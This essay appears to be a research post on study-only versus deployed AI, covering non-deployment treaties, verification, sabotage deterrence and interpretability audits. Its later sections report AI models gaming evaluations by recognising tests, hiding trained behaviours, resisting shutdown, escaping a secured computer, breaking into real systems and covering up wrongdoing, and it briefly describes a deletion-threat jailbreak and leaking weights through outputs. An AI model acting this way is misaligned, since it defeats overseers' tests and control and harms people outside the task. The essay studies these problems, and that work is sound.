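| 6 months | 30 months | 6.7 months |
| 12 months | 60 months | 13 months |

A year's lead over a slightly faster rival would last five years, leaving time for a good deal of study. A three-month lead over a much faster rival would last about 14 weeks, and the doctors in the earlier example needed 20 weeks just to learn an insight and act on it.

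These figures measure only who has the better model. A party that only studies its model may get less done than a rival from the first day, because the rival can immediately deploy a model that is three months older. A lead therefore protects the first party only while older models can't do anything decisive.

Never selling access to its model does help the party keep its lead, because rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Gan finds that cutting off such copying lengthens the time a follower needs to catch up. But secrecy also makes it harder to convince rivals that the party isn't using the model.

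### When deploying is the better choice

Suppose two parties, A and B, each decide whether to study or to deploy. We measure their payoffs against what they would get if both only studied. A party that deploys gains 4 from the work its models do, though this should be much higher if agents speed up growth as they do in RAND's simulations. A party that deploys alone also takes 3 in markets and influence from the other. Each party that deploys adds an expected loss of *c* to both, from accidents and misuse.

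If *c* is 3, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B studies | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A studies | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B studies, A gets 4 by deploying and 0 by studying. If B deploys, A gets −2 by deploying and −6 by studying. A does better by deploying in either case, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and get −2, when they could have had 0 by both studying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

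More generally, deploying is better for A whenever *c* is below 7. If B studies, A gets 7 − *c* by deploying and 0 by studying. If B deploys, A gets 4 − 2*c* by deploying and −3 − *c* by studying. But once *c* is above 2, both parties would prefer that neither deployed. An agreement not to deploy therefore wouldn't help them when *c* is below 2, and they don't need one when *c* is above 7. When *c* is between 2 and 7, both would benefit from an agreement, but both would be tempted to break it.

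Each party would hold back voluntarily if it feared catastrophe enough, but each acts on its own estimate of *c*. If A thinks *c* is 8 and B thinks it is 3, A studies and B deploys. A then expects a payoff of −11, but still won't deploy because it expects −12 if both deploy. Fear of losing to a rival has the opposite effect. If falling behind meant a loss of 10 instead of 3, and the rival gained the same amount, a party would deploy unless *c* was above 14. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind.

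The dangers may not simply add together, either. If one careless deployer is enough to cause a disaster, a second adds little to the risk. Suppose both parties lose 8 whether one of them deploys or both do. A then gets −1 by deploying alone, so it prefers to study if B studies. But if B deploys, A gets −4 by deploying too and −11 by studying. Each party wants to do whatever the other does, so inspections might be enough to keep both studying, without penalties.

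In the original dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties. If inspectors catch a secret deployer with probability *p* and the penalty is 10, A has no reason to cheat once 10*p* exceeds 4, so inspectors must catch more than 40% of violations. Each party gains 2 from the agreement compared with both deploying, so each would pay at most 2 for inspections. Gan reaches a similar condition, that cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

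B's own response can be the penalty for cheating. If the payoffs are yearly, A gains 4 a year by cheating until B finds out and deploys too, and both then lose 2 a year. Over three years, A gains overall from cheating only if B takes more than a year to notice.

Warning time also limits the agreement in Gan's example, in which both countries pause development. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed work, the less time it would need to reach the frontier. This catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 after two years. Cooperation requires a catch-up time of at least about 6.9 months, so it can't last beyond month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 32, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. The other side has time to respond because the cheater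 still has development work to do. A country that had already trained its best model could skip that work.

### Forbidding use while allowing training

In a multilateral non-deployment agreement, several states would promise not to deploy their models, even internally, but could keep training and studying them. The ban would have to apply only above some level of ability, because anyone can already download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agreement would also have to stop developers from releasing the weights of any more capable model.

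By contrast, a ban on training stops developers from making more capable models but can let people keep using the ones they have. The two kinds of agreement therefore take very different amounts of work to violate.

| What the violator already has | What remains to be done | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI chips and no way to make them | Rebuild the industry, then train | A decade or more |
| Chips, but no large data centre | Build one, then train | 6 to 14 months |
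| A large data centre | Train a model | 2 months |
| A trained model | Start running it | Hours to days |

The first estimate comes from Scher and colleagues. For the second, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites one large data centre that took about 4 months to build and a fastest planned time of 12 months for a gigawatt-scale site. The two months for training assume 50,000 chips with the performance used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Preparing the data and testing the training recipe would take longer.

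The last row is the problem for a non-deployment agreement. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 13 minutes. If one copy runs on eight chips, a cluster of 10,000 could switch from training the model to running 1,250 copies of it.

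A state that broke out this way wouldn't transform its economy in a few days, because its companies would have to fit the model into their work and the state would have no experience of deploying anything so capable. But a secret team wouldn't need customers to use the model for AI research or to look for flaws in a rival's software.

Short breakout times are less alarming when every state has them. If one state openly abandoned the agreement, the others could start their own models within days, and knowing this might deter it. The danger comes from secret use, and from attacks that do lasting damage before anyone can respond. Treaties often require states to give notice before they withdraw, but this offers little protection here, since a state could start using its model the day it gave notice, or secretly before then.

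Inspectors would also struggle to tell study from use, since both involve running the model on the same chips. Suppose the agreement lets each state run a billion tokens a day for study, and an agent needs two million tokens to do a programmer's daily work. The study allowance would be enough to replace 500 programmers. A token limit can prevent mass deployment but not a few very valuable uses. If the agreement also allowed AI interpreters that write and run code, inspectors would have to distinguish an agent that studies a model from one that improves it.

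### Stopping before the model exists

These difficulties help explain why Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to restrict AI development. They have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

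People could continue to use existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive inspections. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, adds that deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because weights are easy to copy and a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

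This is a strong objection to an agreement that permits training and forbids use, because it would let every member build the thing that is hardest to control. But a training ban weakens as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have been reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

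Some interpretability work might fall under that restriction. Olah commented on evhub's post that understanding a trained model could give researchers far more information per experiment than a single score does. For example, his team found a cluster of neurons in one image-recognition network that detected curved surfaces, which suggested where to add neurons to make the network better at detecting curves. He was unsure how useful such hints were, because others had made larger improvements by trying many changes at random. If the hints became useful, inspectors would have to decide when studying a model turned into improving one.

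Otherwise, microscope AI could do quite well under the MIRI draft. Researchers could study any existing model, and the draft makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems, which have produced most of microscope AI's findings so far. But people could also use all these models, so the agreement would give nobody a reason to study them instead.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They would prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but fear it wouldn't be enough.

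### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would honour a moratorium. Military leaders want some of the abilities it would prohibit, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

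A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a last resort, destroy the data centres with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that each power will hold back because it expects this response. They think burying the data centres wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the project in the meantime.

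This complicates the plan of relying on a lead. A study-only project, with an enormous data centre, a secret model and no customers, would look to rivals much like a bid for dominance, and they would have to trust that the researchers were only examining the model. Gaining a decisive advantage, one of the two purposes in evhub's account, is also what Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to prevent. They want states to spare data centres that only provide consumer services, so a laboratory that sells its model to everyone might be safer from attack than one that never uses its model.

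They suggest inspections to help states tell the difference, and a study-only project could invite such inspections. But the threat of sabotage, like a ban on training, works best before a model is finished, because an attacker can ruin a training run more easily than it can find every copy of a finished model that fits on a single disk. The attacker could still bomb the chips the model runs on, but with a much greater risk of war.

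### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs: confirming that the computing a state declares is what it says it is, and finding any that it hasn't declared. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
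- sensors such as power meters
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip features, devices and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress. They also consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. That covers training a frontier model, but a secret team running one copy on eight chips would escape notice.

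In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Barnett says relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes counting easier, but smugglers and military sites could hide the rest. In a non-deployment agreement, inspectors could tell from a chip count how much a state could use its models, but not whether it was using them.

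To let inspectors check its training runs, a data centre can keep a register of how it uses every chip, and inspectors can rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside, which is enough for sending text answers but not for taking part in a large training run. This is a promising way to enforce a training ban, but it doesn't suit a non-deployment agreement, because it blocks large training runs, which the agreement permits, while still allowing deployment.

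Electricity use is easier to measure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has established how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

**Inference volume.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This record would reveal a state that was serving millions of customers, but agents doing research inside the data centre might send almost nothing out. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect models that a developer uses only internally to be harder to monitor than those on the market.

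Inspectors could look at content as well as volume. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes classifiers that would read prompts, outputs and any tools the model uses, and flag prohibited research. Similar software might detect an agent writing ordinary programs at a site meant only for study. But it would work only on monitored chips, and a state could try to disguise the prohibited activity.

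**Custody of weights.** To check how a state uses a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy and be able to monitor each one. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded places, which they estimated in 2024 would take one to five years to develop. Someone who controls the servers could still leak the weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect this and tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

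A study-only project can protect its weights from theft more easily than one that serves customers, because findings take up very little space and the site can tightly limit how much data it sends out. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief who used all of it would need nearly three years to send out a terabyte of weights. Compressing the weights would shorten this, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out of the building.

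The most credible non-deployment agreement might therefore have the rivals run a single site together. They would train the model there, so that no copies existed elsewhere, and their researchers would study it under each other's supervision. The findings would belong to everyone. The rivals would still need to check that nobody was training a similar model in secret, which would require most of the inspections that a training ban would.

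### Where governments stand

Britain wants an international agreement, but on human control of AI rather than on giving up its use. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

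- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four forbids training or using AI, and the fourth assumes that people will use it. The third could still matter to a stricter agreement, which would need experienced inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

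In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose participation matters most, was worried enough to agree to a halt. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it. As long as companies can publish their models' weights, anyone can use a model that is a few months behind the best, whatever governments promise about their own models.

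Groups outside government have proposed more ambitious plans. Gan describes Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Like the MIRI draft, the plan would restrict development rather than use.

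Among these proposals, an example rule in Baker and colleagues comes closest to allowing training while forbidding use. Developers would test each new frontier model for how much it could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the rule would bar only large-scale deployment, and only until the developers had dealt with the problem and further tests confirmed it. A laboratory could look inside the model during the wait, but mainly to find out whether it was safe to release.

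## Studying models that are also deployed

A laboratory that looks inside a model to decide whether to release it no longer treats study as a substitute for deployment. Study and deployment can fit together in three ways:

- Study instead of deployment: this is the study-only strategy.
- Study before deployment: developers hold a model back while they examine it, then put it to work if they like what they find.
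- Study alongside deployment: developers go on examining a model while people use it.

A company can study a model before and after release. Anthropic publishes an assessment with each new model, a risk report every three to six months, and shorter reports in between. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

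### Deployment pays for training

The imaginary frontier laboratory described earlier needed 90 insights a year, each bringing in $50 million, to break even. If customers already pay for the training, it needs only ten, because the insights then have to cover only the $500 million a year that the laboratory spends on interpretation.

Study may also make the deployed model safer or more useful. Let *b* be what the laboratory earns or saves in this way each year. As before, *h* × *v* × *k* is its yearly income from insights and *I* the cost of interpretation. Study pays for itself if

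*h* × *v* × *k* + *b* ≥ *I*

If *b* is $300 million, four insights a year are enough to justify the laboratory's work. At $500 million, the work is justified even if the laboratory learns nothing new about the world.

The speed at which people learn also stops limiting the total benefit. Suppose that each year people gain 60 insights worth $2 million each from studying a model and use a billion of its answers worth $3 each. The total is $3.12 billion before subtracting losses from accidents, and the insights account for less than 4% of it. Using twice as many answers would nearly double the total, even if people learned no faster.

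Deploying a model changes what is worth learning. Suppose a fault in the model spoils one answer in 10,000, and each spoiled answer costs $1,000 to correct. At a billion answers a year, the fault costs $100 million annually, so finding it is worth 50 times as much as an average insight about the world. The company therefore has more reason to study the model (the telescope in Olah's comparison) than the world (the stars).

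### Auditing before release

evhub lists four ways Olah hoped interpretability would help, in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on a model's process, and microscopes. The first three are meant for models that somebody will use.

In an audit, developers examine a trained model before release, so that they can discard it and try again if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

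In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a model's internals to repair a safety test that had stopped working. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, known as a steering vector, from the activations during the tests, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%.

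The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem, or lower, if the subtraction made the model behave worse. Still, the 0% was clearly wrong. Correcting it took only one pair of prompts, which worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, a method that had taken the field years of work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a more direct search for the same problem. The researchers used a copy of the model trained to turn activations into sentences, then checked those sentences for signs that the model thought it was being tested.

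| Where the model was working | Turns with signs that it suspected a test |
|---|---|
| Simulated safety tests | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Real coding work inside Anthropic | 0.3% (7 of about 2,700) |

In most of these cases, the model didn't mention the suspicion in its written text. The low figure for real work suggests that the method was detecting something genuine, although it agreed only weakly with a simple probe.

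In November 2026, Anthropic used a different measure for Mythos 5.2, reporting that awareness of being tested seemed to shape what the model did in 43% of test transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the model's good test results.

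### Do auditors need to look inside?

In a review of the 2019 post, Filan asked how well auditors had done at Olah's game. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an answer for AI auditors. Researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour, first with basic tools and then with one additional tool at a time.

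Tools for looking inside a model raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools, on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents. On models trained another way, the rate stayed at about 34%. Even where these tools helped, the agent did better with the best tools that only question a model and read its answers.

*Pando* (2026) suggests why. It compared models that explained their decisions truthfully with models that gave misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any method of examining its internals. When they were misleading or missing, some of those methods did help. This favours interpretability, since auditors worry most about models that mislead them. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers implanted the behaviours in such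 experiments with narrow training. Tools that detect an implanted fault may not detect one that develops naturally.

### Designing models deliberately

Tests can show that a model misbehaves without showing why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a user who gets bomb-making instructions by threatening to delete the model. Developers who discover this still don't know which part of the safeguard failed or how to improve it.

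Olah hoped that developers would learn why their models work and use that understanding to design better ones, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever scores well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) expresses a similar hope, that researchers could trace a model's behaviour to particular choices of data, architecture and training method.

Anthropic attempted this with Mythos Preview. The researchers collected transcripts in which the model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the bad action. They then had two versions of the model continue from that point, one from before the later stages of training and one from after. The later version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but deceived people and took destructive actions slightly less often.

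The researchers struggled to explain these changes from the model's internals, partly because a feature's effect could change during training. In some cases, they found the cause by searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands, which did part of the job that interpretability was supposed to do.

Features can also be unreliable controls on a model's behaviour. In one session, Mythos Preview went looking for passwords it wasn't supposed to have, and a feature for unsafe code was active. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model stopped considering the search. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the danger and refused. In some other situations, a moderate increase in a feature's strength made bad behaviour more common, and only a large increase reduced it.

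Examining a model's internals has worked better when researchers didn't know what to look for. When Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian, researchers got an idea of the cause from descriptions of its activations. They could then search for examples, and this led them to the faulty training data responsible. Nanda similarly says that sparse autoencoders help researchers come up with unexpected explanations, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

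Developers could also build networks that are easy to understand from the start. Google DeepMind reports some progress but no sign that this will become cheap enough for frontier models. Even adding interpretability afterwards can take a lot of storage and computing. The sparse autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 2 took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025.

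### Feedback on how a model works

Olah thought developers might reward models for reaching answers in the right way, much as teachers correct a student's method as well as the answer. But evhub quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors that a model trained this way might learn to fool the people inspecting it.

Suppose a model deceives its users in 1,000 practice tasks, and a detector that reads its activations catches 900 of these. If developers penalise the model each time it is caught, the detector may stop flagging deception because the model has become honest, or because it now deceives people in the way the detector missed in the other 100 tasks. The developers can no longer use the detector to find out which.

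Anthropic avoided this with Mythos Preview by sending the feedback to people. During training, its researchers monitored features linked to ideas such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged a transcript if a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. They sometimes corrected training problems they found this way, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its activations.

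In one flagged case, a task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so a system that scored only results would have rewarded it. The researchers worried that such rewards could teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

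At that threshold, each feature would flag about 10,000 of every million similar transcripts. Another Claude model therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read only the most worrying ones. Human attention still limits how much people can check, but the model can be deployed before they understand everything it has learned.

Understanding a fault does not necessarily remove it. Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task, and Anthropic found signs inside the model that it recognised these actions as transgressions at the time.

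### Amodei's race and Nanda's retreat

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) described a race between interpretability and advances in the models. Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, which would reliably reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults. Progress in interpretability had been rapid. Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

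Amodei would bet on such a scan within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also wants export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability before building the most powerful AI.

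Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has become less hopeful about the field. By Wiblin's account, Nanda sees no way to reach deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance of a "medium big deal". Interpretability could make deception easier to catch, but neither it nor any other method could guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

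In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described the resulting programme. Researchers choose a practical problem with a measurable test of success and try the simplest method first. They limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally two weeks. The team was disappointed by attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, though it didn't rule out later success.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model writes. When models resisted being shut down, one of Nanda's colleagues read their reasoning and found that the models were trying to finish some math problems. They stopped resisting when told that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

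Probes also take little enough compute to run on everything a deployed model does, whereas having another language model check its work might take 100 times as much. Wiblin cites probes that identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy. Even that accuracy leaves people plenty of work. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misclassifies 0.1% of both harmful and harmless requests, it raises about ten false alarms for each harmful request it catches.

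Nanda would combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the model can evade every safeguard in 5% of cases, perhaps by recognising tests, adding more safeguards of the same kind can't reduce the failure rate below 5%.

The evidence from 2026 fits Nanda's view better. Anthropic found the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview by watching people use it, after an audit that included work on its internals. Amodei could still be right about the longer run. Their disagreement matters less than it seems to for a company that deploys its models, because even a crude steering vector can make an otherwise unreliable test useful. Microscope AI, however, needs the deep understanding that Nanda doubts will come in time.

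### What deployment gives up

Watching a model in use can reveal faults that are too rare for tests to catch. Early versions of Mythos Preview clearly covered up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, a test of 10,000 sessions would have a 1% chance of including a case, but ten million real sessions would include about ten cases.

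Testing a model alone can also miss the effect of the software around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same supporting software raised one model to the top score on a measure but left another model's score unchanged.

But people learn about these faults from events that may already have harmed someone. A strict study-only party avoids that risk because its model never acts. Studying an agent before deployment doesn't offer the same protection, because auditors have to let it act. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs,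 the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases. An evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were mistakenly connected to the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search found only three of the four incidents. After such disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

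Commercial pressure may also reduce how much companies study their models, or change why they do it. A company gains directly from research that makes its own models safer or easier to sell, but much less from extracting a protein ratio that any doctor can use. Amodei hopes to sell explanations in industries such as mortgage lending, where the law can require lenders to explain their decisions. Those sales would fund work on explaining a model's answers, which is different from learning new things about the world.

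Outside researchers can't easily make up the difference because, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out, they often lack access to the frontier models people most want to examine for safety. Google DeepMind's change of direction also leaves less effort for the full reverse engineering that microscope AI needs, although the team attributes the change to slow progress rather than commercial pressure.

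### A delay for the riskiest models

A company could recover some of the lost safety by waiting before it deploys its most dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

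Anthropic now relies more on restricting what each user can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Neither measure does much to protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company published its assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from misalignment as unlikely in external use compared with internal use. If that is right, delaying only the public release leaves most of this risk in place.

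Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours. During that time, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. A few dozen significant incidents followed. In one, a tester asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

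Delaying a model's release longer would cost far more than the study itself. Anthropic's revenue is about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 20%, each day of delay would cost about $37 million, and a month would cost $1.1 billion. The alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time, but even 1,000 hours at $500 an hour would cost $500,000.

This is why it makes sense to delay only the riskiest models. Developers can choose them by what they are able to do, which is easier to test than how they will behave. Let *c* be the expected loss from deploying such a model immediately, *f* the share of that loss that study during the delay would prevent, and *w* the cost of waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

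*f* × *c* > *w*

If a month of study prevents 30% of the expected loss, that loss must exceed about $3.7 billion to justify the $1.1 billion. A society that counts harm to everyone might accept such a delay even if a company that counts only its own losses would not.

Waiting longer before deploying a model helps only if the tests can find more problems. The software used to audit Mythos Preview could not easily imitate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred, so a month of the same tests might have missed it too. Developers could instead start with a small group of staff, give the model few permissions at first and extend them as they learn how it behaves. This would count as deployment from the first session, but it would be safer than releasing the model throughout the company after a day.
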